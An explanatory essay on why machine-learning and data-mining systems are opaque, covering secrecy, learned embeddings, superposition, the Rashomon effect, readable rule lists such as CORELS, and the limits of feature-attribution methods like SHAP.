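# Why data-mining and machine-learning systems are opaque, and how they change behaviour without giving reasons

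## What does it mean to call an algorithm opaque?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into an output. It is opaque to a person who cannot understand the grounds for that output. Complaints about opacity have multiplied since software began to order social-media feeds, score borrowers, pick tax returns for audit and recommend what to buy or watch. The people affected often cannot learn why they got a particular result, and sometimes the people who built the software cannot either.

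Suppose a woman's phone suggests at six in the evening that she walk home instead of taking the bus, and she does. If a friend asks why the message came just then, she can only guess. Perhaps she had sat still all day, or perhaps the buses were full. An engineer on the team that built the system knows what it is meant to do, such as raise the daily step count, and which data go into it, but even he may not know why it sent her that message at six. In 2013, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov described phones that would ping people whenever they were about to do something unhealthy or unwise. "We wouldn't necessarily need to know why the action would be wrong", he wrote, in a passage that the philosopher John Danaher quotes in *The Threat of Algocracy*.

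### Rules that people write and rules that come from data

Not all software is opaque. Suppose a tax inspector decides that any return claiming more than 30% of income as business expenses should be reviewed, and a programmer writes a program that flags those returns. Anyone who knows the rule can predict which returns the program will flag, and can argue that 30% is the wrong figure. The inspector had the reason for each flag in mind before the program produced it.

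Now suppose the agency has a few hundred thousand old returns and its auditors' findings on each one. A programmer picks a general mathematical form with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then computes a prediction for each old return, compares the predictions with the findings, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats. The result is a learned model, a function whose parameters come from fitting data rather than from a programmer's decision. For a new return, the model gives a prediction, such as a 12% chance that an audit would find unpaid tax.

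*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) uses "algorithm" for the procedure that someone applies to data, and "trained model" for the result. In everyday talk, "the algorithm" usually means both. The paper gives a small example that starts from the form *y = β₀ + β₁X + ε*, where *y* is the outcome, *X* is something measured about the case, *ε* is random noise and the two *β*s are unknown parameters. Training on data supplies values for the unknowns, which gives the estimated model *ŷ = 5 + 3X*. For a case with *X* = 4, the prediction is 17. If the true outcome is 19, the prediction error, *y − ŷ*, is 2. Training is a search for parameter values that keep such errors small over many cases.

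An algorithm learned the 5 and the 3 from data, but anyone can read the formula and see that each extra unit of *X* adds 3 to the prediction. So learning from data does not make a model opaque by itself. Shmueli and Tafti place regression formulas like this one at the transparent end of a range, with neural networks (models that pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations) towards the black-box end. Brent Mittelstadt, in a chapter on how to explain AI systems, notes that models can consist of millions of features whose behaviours depend on one another. An engineer can see every number in such a model and rerun the calculation exactly, yet still have nothing to offer as a reason for the result.

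### Data mining and Zarsky's line

Much of the older debate uses the term data mining, which means using algorithms to search large datasets for patterns. These patterns may describe past events, such as frauds in bank records, or predict future ones, such as which prisoner will reoffend. In *Data Mining as Search*, the law professor Tal Zarsky (2013) adopts a more technical definition from Fayyad and colleagues (1996): the "nontrivial process of identifying valid, novel, potentially useful and ultimately understandable patterns in data".

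Zarsky is mainly interested in pattern-based searches, in which analysts choose the datasets and how much error to accept, but do not decide in advance which factors will count. They let the software sort the data, then apply the rules that emerge to new cases. In a subject-based search, people decide beforehand what the software should look for. Zarsky warns against exaggerating how automatic these searches are, since the analysts' choices shape the result even when outsiders do not notice them.

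Read strictly, the phrase "ultimately understandable" in that definition would exclude from data mining any search whose patterns no human can grasp. But Zarsky's own earlier article, *Governmental Data Mining and its Alternatives* (2011), allows for such searches. It distinguishes interpretable processes, which people can reduce "to a human language explanation" (Zarsky's wording, as quoted by Danaher), from non-interpretable ones, which rest on factors too complex for people to understand. The distinction matters most where an institution has promised human oversight. A tax agency may require an official to approve every audit the software proposes, but Danaher points out that the official is badly placed to second-guess a non-interpretable process.

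This distinction is a little too sharp. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can comprehend a model or a decision, so how interpretable a model is depends on who is trying to comprehend it. A statistician may easily understand a formula that makes no sense to the person whose benefits depend on it. Danaher notes in a footnote that many specialists seem to mean "interpretable by appropriately trained peers", which he thinks is not enough for political purposes.

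How opaque a system is also depends partly on its programmers' choices. Drawing on another Zarsky article, *Transparent Predictions*, Danaher (2014) explains in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)* that programmers can set out to build a system based on a coherent causal theory that they could explain to anyone who cared to listen. Whether doing so makes the system less accurate is a separate dispute.

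An algorithm can also be opaque at the level of detail. Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse that uses what the trade calls chaotic storage. Each arriving item gets a barcode and goes wherever there is free space, so very different products end up side by side, and workers fill orders by following a route that software has plotted. Everybody understands that the purpose is to waste less space and move stock faster. But no worker could keep track of all the barcodes and gaps on the shelves, so none could say why a given item is where it is. Nothing in Danaher's description requires machine learning, and even a simple rule is more than a person can follow when it is applied to enough items.

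Danaher asks whether it would be enough for a tax agency to give citizens a rough account of this sort, such as that its system picks out likely evaders. He says it would not, because people subject to coercion should be able to examine the factors that single them out, though he does not ask that they understand every detail of the system. Even if one rejects his standard, calling a system "opaque" means little without saying to whom it is opaque and at what level of detail.

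### Recommendations and nudges

The systems that most people encounter daily are recommender systems, which select and order items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will react to each. A typical one uses data on engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. The model represents each user and each post by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts to help predict reactions. For every candidate post, the model estimates how likely the user is to click on it, reply to it or keep watching. The software combines these estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It is true that a post came first because it scored highest, but this hardly gives the user the explanation they wanted.

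A ranking can also influence people, as the phone's message influenced its owner. Behaviour modification is an intervention designed to change what people do, whether or not they notice it. Shmueli and Tafti take their formal definition from the behavioural scientist Susan Michie and colleagues, who define a behaviour-modification technique as the smallest observable and repeatable part of such an intervention. The best-known technique is the nudge, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge is any feature of how someone presents a choice that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or substantially changing the economic incentives. For example, a canteen manager can nudge customers by moving fruit to eye level, but doubling the price of cake is not a nudge because it changes their incentives.

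Some of these online interventions are easy to see, such as a chatbot's reply, a notification or a row of recommended films. Among those that are harder to spot, Shmueli and Tafti list feed filtering, comment moderation, deceptive interface design and A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compares what they do.

Influence and opacity don't always occur together. People understand how a speed bump changes driving, and a weather model may be opaque without influencing anyone's behaviour. The phone's message combines the two. It is a nudge by the usual definition, because the bus is still running and costs the same, and neither the woman nor the engineer knows what prompted it. The canteen manager, by contrast, could explain why the fruit was moved.

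### Hiddenness and opacity

People who feel uneasy about such systems often describe their worry first as one about privacy, which Danaher thinks mixes up two complaints. The hiddenness concern is that data is collected and used covertly, without the consent of the people whose data it is. Danaher grounds this concern in privacy and control over personal information. The opacity concern is that the systems work in ways human reason cannot access. He grounds this concern in political legitimacy, on the view that public decisions need procedures that the people affected can follow and take part in.

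He illustrates the hiddenness concern with an April 2014 judgment in which the European Court of Justice struck down a directive requiring telecoms operators to store customer data for up to two years. The court objected to a serious interference with private life, and would have objected just the same if the only analysis run on the records were a simple count. Conversely, the woman with the phone might have agreed to every item of data the app collects, and even have a printed list of them, and still find the message at six just as puzzling.

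Danaher (2014), following Zarsky, divides prediction into three stages: collecting the data, analysing them to produce a prediction, and using the prediction to guide a decision. Openness would require something different at each stage. At collection, an agency would disclose which data it gathers. At analysis, it might release the source code or build an interpretable system from the start. At use, it would explain what it does with the predictions and how often they are wrong. Hiddenness is mostly a problem at collection and use, while opacity is mostly a problem at analysis, so readers learn little from even an honest privacy notice about the grounds for any one output.

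### Two lists of causes

Danaher argues that building systems people can understand may be possible in principle, but that three obstacles together make it exceptionally difficult. First, the law protects many systems from disclosure, either as trade secrets or because a government does not want people to game them. Second, data mining increasingly relies on machine learning, so no person chooses the rules and programmers often cannot say exactly why a system produced an output. Third, algorithms seldom work alone. Teams build new ones on top of existing code and combine them into what Danaher calls algorithmic ecosystems, where the useful output comes from the interaction of all the parts. He adds that even if one person could take apart and understand such an ecosystem, the work would be slow and laborious. He supports these claims with citations and has no measurements of his own, so they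 establish that the obstacles exist but are weaker evidence of how large each one is.

In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) categorises opacity differently, focusing on software that classifies and ranks, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. She combines existing research with some hands-on testing of code. She distinguishes opacity due to deliberate corporate or state secrecy, opacity due to technical illiteracy, and opacity due to the mathematical character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they become useful.

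| Source of the opacity | In Danaher's list? | In Burrell's list? | Opaque to whom | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes | Yes | Everyone outside the firm or agency | Disclosure, or confidential inspection by a court or regulator |
| Lack of technical training | Not as a separate cause | Yes | Most users, officials and judges | Teaching, plain-language accounts, independent experts |
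| The learned model itself | Yes | Yes, together with scale | Everyone, its engineers included | A simpler model, or partial explanations produced afterwards |
| An ecosystem of algorithms | Yes | Not as a separate form | Everyone, as regards the whole; each team may know its own part | Records of how the parts connect, and tests of the whole from outside |

The gap in Danaher's list is a little surprising, because he had noticed the problem himself. In his 2014 piece he doubted that openness about the analytical stage would do much to hold anyone to account, since most people lack the expertise to evaluate an algorithm. He probably left this out later because his concern had shifted to systems that even experts can't understand. Burrell's list has no separate category for systems whose components are intelligible individually but not together. The omission matters because a large enough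 collection of hand-written rules can baffle its owners even if it contains no learned model, whereas a single neural network can baffle them on its own, even when it is open to inspection.

Burrell argues that choosing a remedy depends on recognising which form of opacity is at work, and the table supports this. A law that forces a company to publish its code addresses secrecy but may do nothing about other forms of opacity. Training more judges in statistics helps with models that a statistician can understand. A company that could explain a decision but would prefer not to can also claim that the mathematics is too complicated, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether this is true.

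The woman with the phone may face all four obstacles. The engineer has permission to look and the training to understand what he sees, so his only obstacles are the model and the system around it.

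## Why can engineers not read what a model has learned?

The engineer who cannot explain the message at six could open the file that holds the model's parameters, but the numbers may not help him much. A recommender small enough to work through by hand shows one reason why.

### Different numbers, same recommendations

Many recommender systems score an item for a user by taking the dot product of their embeddings. The software multiplies each number in the user's embedding by the number in the same position in the item's, then adds up the results. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe this method, which was popular among the leading teams in a contest to predict Netflix customers' film ratings. They call the numbers in the embeddings factors. Each of a film's factors measures how much of some characteristic the film has, and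 the user's matching factor measures how much she likes that characteristic.

Suppose a model with two factors gives a user the embedding (2, 1), a comedy (1, 0) and a thriller (0, 1). The comedy's score is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 and the thriller's is 2×0 + 1×1 = 1, so the model ranks the comedy first. An engineer looking at these numbers might well label factor 1 "humour" and factor 2 "suspense", and conclude that this user likes humour twice as much as suspense.

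Now suppose a fixed rule changes all the embeddings. For each user, it replaces the second number with the sum of both numbers. For each film, it subtracts the second number from the first. The user becomes (2, 3), the comedy stays at (1, 0) and the thriller becomes (−1, 1). The comedy still scores 2×1 + 3×0 = 2 and the thriller still scores 2×(−1) + 3×1 = 1, so the user gets the same recommendations. But according to the engineer's labels, the user now prefers suspense, and the thriller has a negative amount of humour.

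The rule works for any user (*a*, *b*) and any film (*c*, *d*). The new score is *a*(*c* − *d*) + (*a* + *b*)*d*. The terms −*ad* and +*ad* cancel, leaving the old score, *ac* + *bd*. Infinitely many other rules also leave every score unchanged, so the factors have no fixed meaning, even if the engineer has every rating and score.

In practice, training usually narrows the choice. The objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is in Koren and colleagues' basic model the sum over all known ratings of

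(*r* − *q·p*)² + λ(‖*q*‖² + ‖*p*‖²)

where *r* is the user's actual rating, *p* and *q* are the embeddings of the user and the film, and ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *p*. The second part is a penalty on large numbers, and λ sets how much it counts. Its purpose is to stop the model from fitting old ratings so closely that it predicts new ones badly. It also happens to count against the change above, which makes the numbers bigger. But it has no effect on rotations, which turn all the embeddings through the same angle and leave their lengths alone. The last row of this table shows a rotation of about 53 degrees.

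| Version | User | Comedy | Thriller | Scores | Sum of all squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 7 |
| Changed by the rule | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 16 |
| Original, rotated | (0.4, 2.2) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 2 and 1 | 7 |

After the rotation, the user seems to care about almost nothing except factor 2, and the penalty gives no ground for preferring either version.

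This can mislead even engineers who never try to name a factor. They often measure how alike two items are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the original version, the comedy and the thriller have a cosine of 0, so they look unrelated. After the change of coordinates it is about −0.7, so they look nearly opposite. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024), a paper from Netflix, proves that one common training objective leaves such similarities arbitrary, because anyone can stretch or shrink individual factors without altering a prediction. In an extreme case, each item is similar only to itself. When the penalty applies to users and items separately, as in Koren and colleagues' objective, the stretching is no longer possible but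 the rotations are.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training is at fault, not the measure, and proves that embeddings can no longer be stretched if every one must have length 1. This seems right, and it helps with finding similar films, but it doesn't show what factor 1 means, because the embeddings can still be rotated without changing their length.

People can still sometimes make sense of factors. When Koren and colleagues plotted films by the two most important factors in the Netflix data, one axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads. The other ran from mainstream, formulaic films to quirky independent ones. But they could name these axes only because they knew the films and saw which ones were close together. Their models use perhaps 20 to 100 factors, and they accept that some may be "completely uninterpretable".

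### Burrell's two examples

Engineers have some reason to expect the inside of a neural network to be easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can scramble a model's word embeddings, much as above, without changing the result, so long as the next layer unscrambles them. In many other layers this isn't possible, because each unit (or neuron) applies its own non-linear step, such as replacing any negative number with zero, and a rotation before that step would change the result. So each unit in such a layer has a specific function, and an engineer could hope to find out what it is.

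Burrell examined a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A hidden layer of units combines the pixels of an image, and the output is a guess at the digit. A person dividing up this task might have one unit detect a horizontal bar, another a closed loop and another a diagonal stroke. Burrell could look at the whole network, which is tiny by commercial standards, but when she displayed the weights of the hidden units as pictures, she found no such division. Training had produced combinations of pixels that work well together but do not match any part of a digit that a person would name.

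Burrell's other example is a spam filter, which is much easier to read. The filter ignores word order and gives each word in a message a weight based on how strongly it is associated with spam. For example, "our" might add 0.5 to a message's score and "click" 0.4, and the filter blocks any message whose total passes some threshold. An engineer can list every contribution to the total. However, Burrell observes that people recognise spam by its genre, such as a phishing message or a letter from a supposed Nigerian official with money to move. The filter does not represent genres, and many of the words it weights most heavily are mundane.

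An engineer can give a complete and correct account of why this filter blocked a message, so it would be hard to call the filter a black box. But someone whose job application went to the spam folder would not accept that account as a reason. The digit network also has this problem, and nobody can put even its intermediate steps into words.

### More features than units

Even a better-organised network than Burrell's digit network would often not have a unit for each stroke, for two reasons.

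One problem is that networks tend to use distributed representations, in which each concept involves many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. In the rotated row of the table, for example, humour is now a mixture of factors 1 and 2. This wouldn't matter much if it were the only problem, because an engineer could look for the rotation that gives each concept its own axis again.

The other is superposition, in which a layer of the network represents more features than it has dimensions (the number of values in the layer). A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture, though Elhage and colleagues admit they have no fully satisfactory definition. If there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

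Elhage and colleagues showed this with a very small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually all present, the network stored only the two most important, as directions at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

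Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is fully present, each of its neighbours appears to be 31% present. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The other two corners get negative readings, which the network can discard by setting them to zero, and it can also filter out small positive ones. Interference causes problems mainly when several features occur together, which rare features seldom do, so the network could store more features as they became rarer.

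If one corner of the pentagon lies along the first axis, the first number goes up for three of the features and down for the other two. An engineer looking at that number alone would think it responds to an odd mixture of things. Engineers find the same in language models, where Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

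Elhage and colleagues said in 2022 that it was unclear how far their toy result applied to real networks. Liu, Liu and Gore later examined four families of openly available language models and found strong superposition in all of them (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025). These models must represent more than 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), plus any more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still calls superposition a hypothesis. It also reports that researchers have recovered many features much clearer than single neurons by looking for directions instead of units.

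### Why scale makes it worse

Large models have too many parameters for an engineer to read in a reasonable time. The large version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 340 million. Reading one per second, day and night, would take almost eleven years, and today's leading models are far larger. Reading them individually would not be enough either, because the parameters have to be understood together. A hundred features can interact in 4,950 pairs, and ten thousand can interact in about 50 million.

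Scale also makes superposition more useful. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. Five features in two dimensions interfere badly, but for 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the formula that Liu and colleagues use gives a theoretical minimum of about 1.5% for the largest overlap between any two. A wide network can therefore store a huge number of rare features with little interference.

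Liu and colleagues' results suggest that adding units to a network does not give every feature a unit to itself. In their toy model, widening a network reduced interference, and therefore errors, but the features still shared units. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition made smaller errors. Their measurements suggest that large language models work the same way. If so, developers who train for accuracy are also selecting for networks that are hard to read.

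### Equally good models with different reasons

Even if engineers overcame all this and could read exactly which patterns a model relies on, they might still be unable to explain why it relies on those patterns and not others.

Very different models can predict the same outcome about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is a formula that predicts an outcome from five variables, chosen from thirty. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and often many of the resulting formulas have errors within 1% of the best. He writes out three such formulas. All three are easy to read, but the first two have no variable in common, so reading them does not show which variables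 matter.

Breiman found the same with neural networks. He trained a small network 100 times on simple data, changing only the parameters' random starting values. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. More recently, researchers have listed or described whole sets of equally good models for some simple types, such as decision trees. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes from this work that the effect occurs in a wide variety of datasets, and uses it to argue for simple models.

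These differences may matter even if all the models give good predictions in testing, because a test only covers data like the test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, which the developers set aside for testing and which is of the same kind as the training data. The paper then examines how such models behave on new kinds of data.

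D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points, yet two classifiers disagreed on 16% of the images on average. When the researchers heavily pixelated the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

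The effect was smaller when the researchers altered brightness instead, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Heavy pixelation is also an extreme test, though a person would find it easier than the classifiers did. Still, the experiment rules out the explanation that all the classifiers learned the same flaw from the training data, since they would then have failed to the same degree.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a BERT-based model to judge how similar two sentences are, again changing only the seeds. All of them agreed well with human judgements. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.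 So some versions relied on gender much more than others, although nobody had decided that they should.

This can look arbitrary to the person affected. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses a loan applicant whom one model rejects and another, equally accurate model would accept. Such disagreements are most common near the cut-off between yes and no, and earlier work that the paper cites found that they disproportionately affect minorities. Even if a bank accurately tells the applicant which factors counted against her in its model, it has not explained why it used that model.

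Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, give some grounds for thinking that disagreement between similarly accurate models can be limited. They studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend, and trained alternatives to it on records of about 17,500 releases. Models with similar accuracy but different weights agreed about individual inmates far more often than they would in the theoretical worst case. But these were simple scoring formulas, under rules that, for example, prevented progress in rehabilitation from raising anyone's risk score. Neural networks have much more freedom to differ. Even if two formulas both rate a man as high-risk, one may do so mainly because of his education and the other because of his age when he first offended.

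Language models show a similar gap between what they do and how they do it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models agreed early in training, then diverged. The larger ones later converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Greater scale may therefore make models' outputs less dependent on chance, even though it makes the models harder to read.

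Models that produce similar outputs can work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how versions of a 14-million-parameter language model, each trained from a different random seed, pick out the right meaning of an ambiguous word. The versions developed this ability in much the same way during training, but the components that mattered most for it were in different layers from one version to another. An engineer who had worked out how one version does this would have to look again after retraining the model with a new seed.

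### What engineers do know

Engineers do know a model's objective exactly, because somebody wrote it down. The engineer would know, for example, if the objective behind the message at six ignored whether people enjoy walking in the rain.

They also know the architecture, meaning the model's general form and the inputs it receives, so they can rule out some explanations. If the model receives no data about buses, the message cannot have been a response to a report that the buses were full, although the model might have picked up something related, such as the time of day. Likewise, a recommender that only takes dot products of fixed embeddings cannot account for a user's mood this evening.

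Knowledge of the data can explain some strange behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink was a good sign of cancer in the training photographs. Someone can understand this without decoding the parameters, but only if they know how the photographs were made and think to test the system on lesions with and without ink.

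Finally, engineers can measure how often a model is wrong, for which groups it is wrong most often, and how its outputs change when they alter an input. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for any behaviour that matters in use, since good results on ordinary test data do not guarantee it. The engineer could send the six o'clock message to a random half of users and find, say, that it adds 300 steps a day on average. That would be a good reason to keep sending it, but it would not explain why the model picked the woman or six o'clock.

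## Can a model be built to be readable, or explained afterwards?

The engineer might have been able to explain the six o'clock message if he had built a model he could read. Without one, he could try a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the model has produced it, or he could look for meaning in the model's internal numbers.

### A rule list that matched a commercial score

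The US justice system makes wide use of COMPAS, a commercial score, in decisions about bail and parole. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a readable alternative, using records from Broward County, Florida. Their program, CORELS, produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

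1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In ten rounds of testing on cases held back from training, CORELS's rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%.

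The list looks like something a person might jot down, but it comes from data. CORELS searches for the list with the smallest value of

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds them one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates a limit below which no way of finishing the list could bring the total. If even that limit is worse than the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and everything that begins with it. Once it has checked or discarded every list, it has proved that no other list made from the same candidate rules would do better on the training data. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried,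 this generally took about ten minutes.

The comparison with COMPAS is limited evidence for readable models. Both methods are wrong about a third of the time, so neither predicts arrests well. COMPAS is also not a learned model. Experts designed it, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks people could read it if the company published it. So COMPAS is opaque because the company keeps it secret, and matching its accuracy doesn't show that readable models can match neural networks.

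There is better evidence that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes. On the same records, Angelino and colleagues found their rule lists as accurate as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults, then explain it. Rudin, a computer scientist who also worked on CORELS, was part of a team that submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team correct errors in the data and false assumptions about its source.

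Readable models are also easier to challenge. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see that the first rule predicts his arrest from his age and sex alone, and object that this is unfair. He would have much more trouble finding a fault in his COMPAS score. Rudin notes that if clerks get 1% of the entries on a COMPAS form wrong, more than half of forms will contain a mistake. With 130 entries, about 73% will (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

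### Beyond tables

Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to explain why accurate, readable models exist. If the data allow a great many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple. She presents this as a theory that still needs confirming.

The argument is most convincing for tabular data, in which each column already means something, such as age or outstanding debt. Much of the model's readability comes from the choice of those columns. The argument is less convincing for photographs, because no short rule about individual pixels can distinguish one bird from another.

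Rudin describes neural networks that classify images by comparison. During training, the network selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how similar parts of a new image are to each prototype, multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so they are not post-hoc explanations. But only the last step is readable. Earlier layers determine what counts as similar, so a birdwatcher who sees that the network matched two throats may still not know which features made them count as similar.

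Whether a model that handles text can be readable depends on the task. The word-weight spam filter is readable, and the New York team's data included free-text repair tickets, but these systems only have to produce a score. A program that answers questions in fluent English needs far more patterns than anyone could read through, so a three-rule list could not replace it.

A platform could make its feed readable by showing the newest posts first, but it would have to stop ranking by predicted engagement. Part of an ordinary feed may be readable anyway, since an engineer may be able to say truthfully that a post came first because the model estimated an 8% chance that the user would reply to it. But that estimate comes from embeddings whose factors have no fixed meaning. Rudin limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and to finding faults in models, so feeds are not its main concern. *The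 Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also separates high-stakes from low-stakes uses, and counts online advertising as low-stakes.

Even where readable models would work, companies have reasons not to build them. Such models take more expertise and computing time to build, and it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This seems worth having even if she is too optimistic about readable models, because it would show where black boxes are more accurate. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) think that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate, and say that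 this is why researchers have put so much effort into post-hoc methods.

### Dividing the credit between inputs

Many post-hoc methods use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. This is easy for the spam filter, where the contributions add up. When inputs interact, someone has to decide how to divide their combined effect among them.

SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Imagine switching the inputs one at a time, in random order, from a baseline value to their actual value. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

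φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a bank's model has two inputs, a steady job and a clean credit record, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. An output of 1 means that the bank approves the loan. The applicant has both, and the baseline is 0 for both. For the first input, the formula becomes

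φ₁ = ½[*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})]

If the model requires both a job and a clean record (an AND model), the first input gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. If either is enough (an OR model), it gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. The second input also gets ½ in both cases, because the inputs play the same role.

| Model | Neither | Job only | Record only | Both | Shapley values | Output if the applicant loses her job |
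|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |

The applicant may want to know whether she would still get the loan if she lost her job. She would not under the AND model but would under the OR model, yet the explanation is the same for both. Running the model again with the job set to 0 would answer her question.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove much more general theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. These cover inputs that vary continuously or take more than a few values, so the yes-or-no case only illustrates them. The theorems concern methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds together a separate function of each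 input, each input gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

Completeness can make an attribution misleading, even in a model with one input. Suppose a health app gives anyone who sleeps *h* hours a risk score of (*h* − 7.5)². A man who sleeps 5 hours scores 6.25. If the baseline is 10 hours, it also scores 6.25, so a complete method must give his sleep an attribution of zero. He might conclude that sleep makes no difference to his score, but one more hour would cut it to 2.25. The attribution depends only on the scores at 5 and 10 hours, and a flexible model's scores near 5 hours could take almost any values without changing those two.

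Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of interpreting such attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at whether an input matters, or whether raising it would raise or lower the output. As an example of research this affects, they cite a clinical-trial analysis that interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

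These worst-case results don't show that the conclusion about the trials was false, and most attribution methods are reliable for someone who knows the model is linear. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with altered inputs. This works well for a question about one input, but it takes much more computation if many inputs might change together.

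### Explanations that disagree

Different methods of explaining a model's output often give different explanations for the same output. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into these disagreements. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy listed as a reason for refusing a loan by one method and as a reason for granting it by another.

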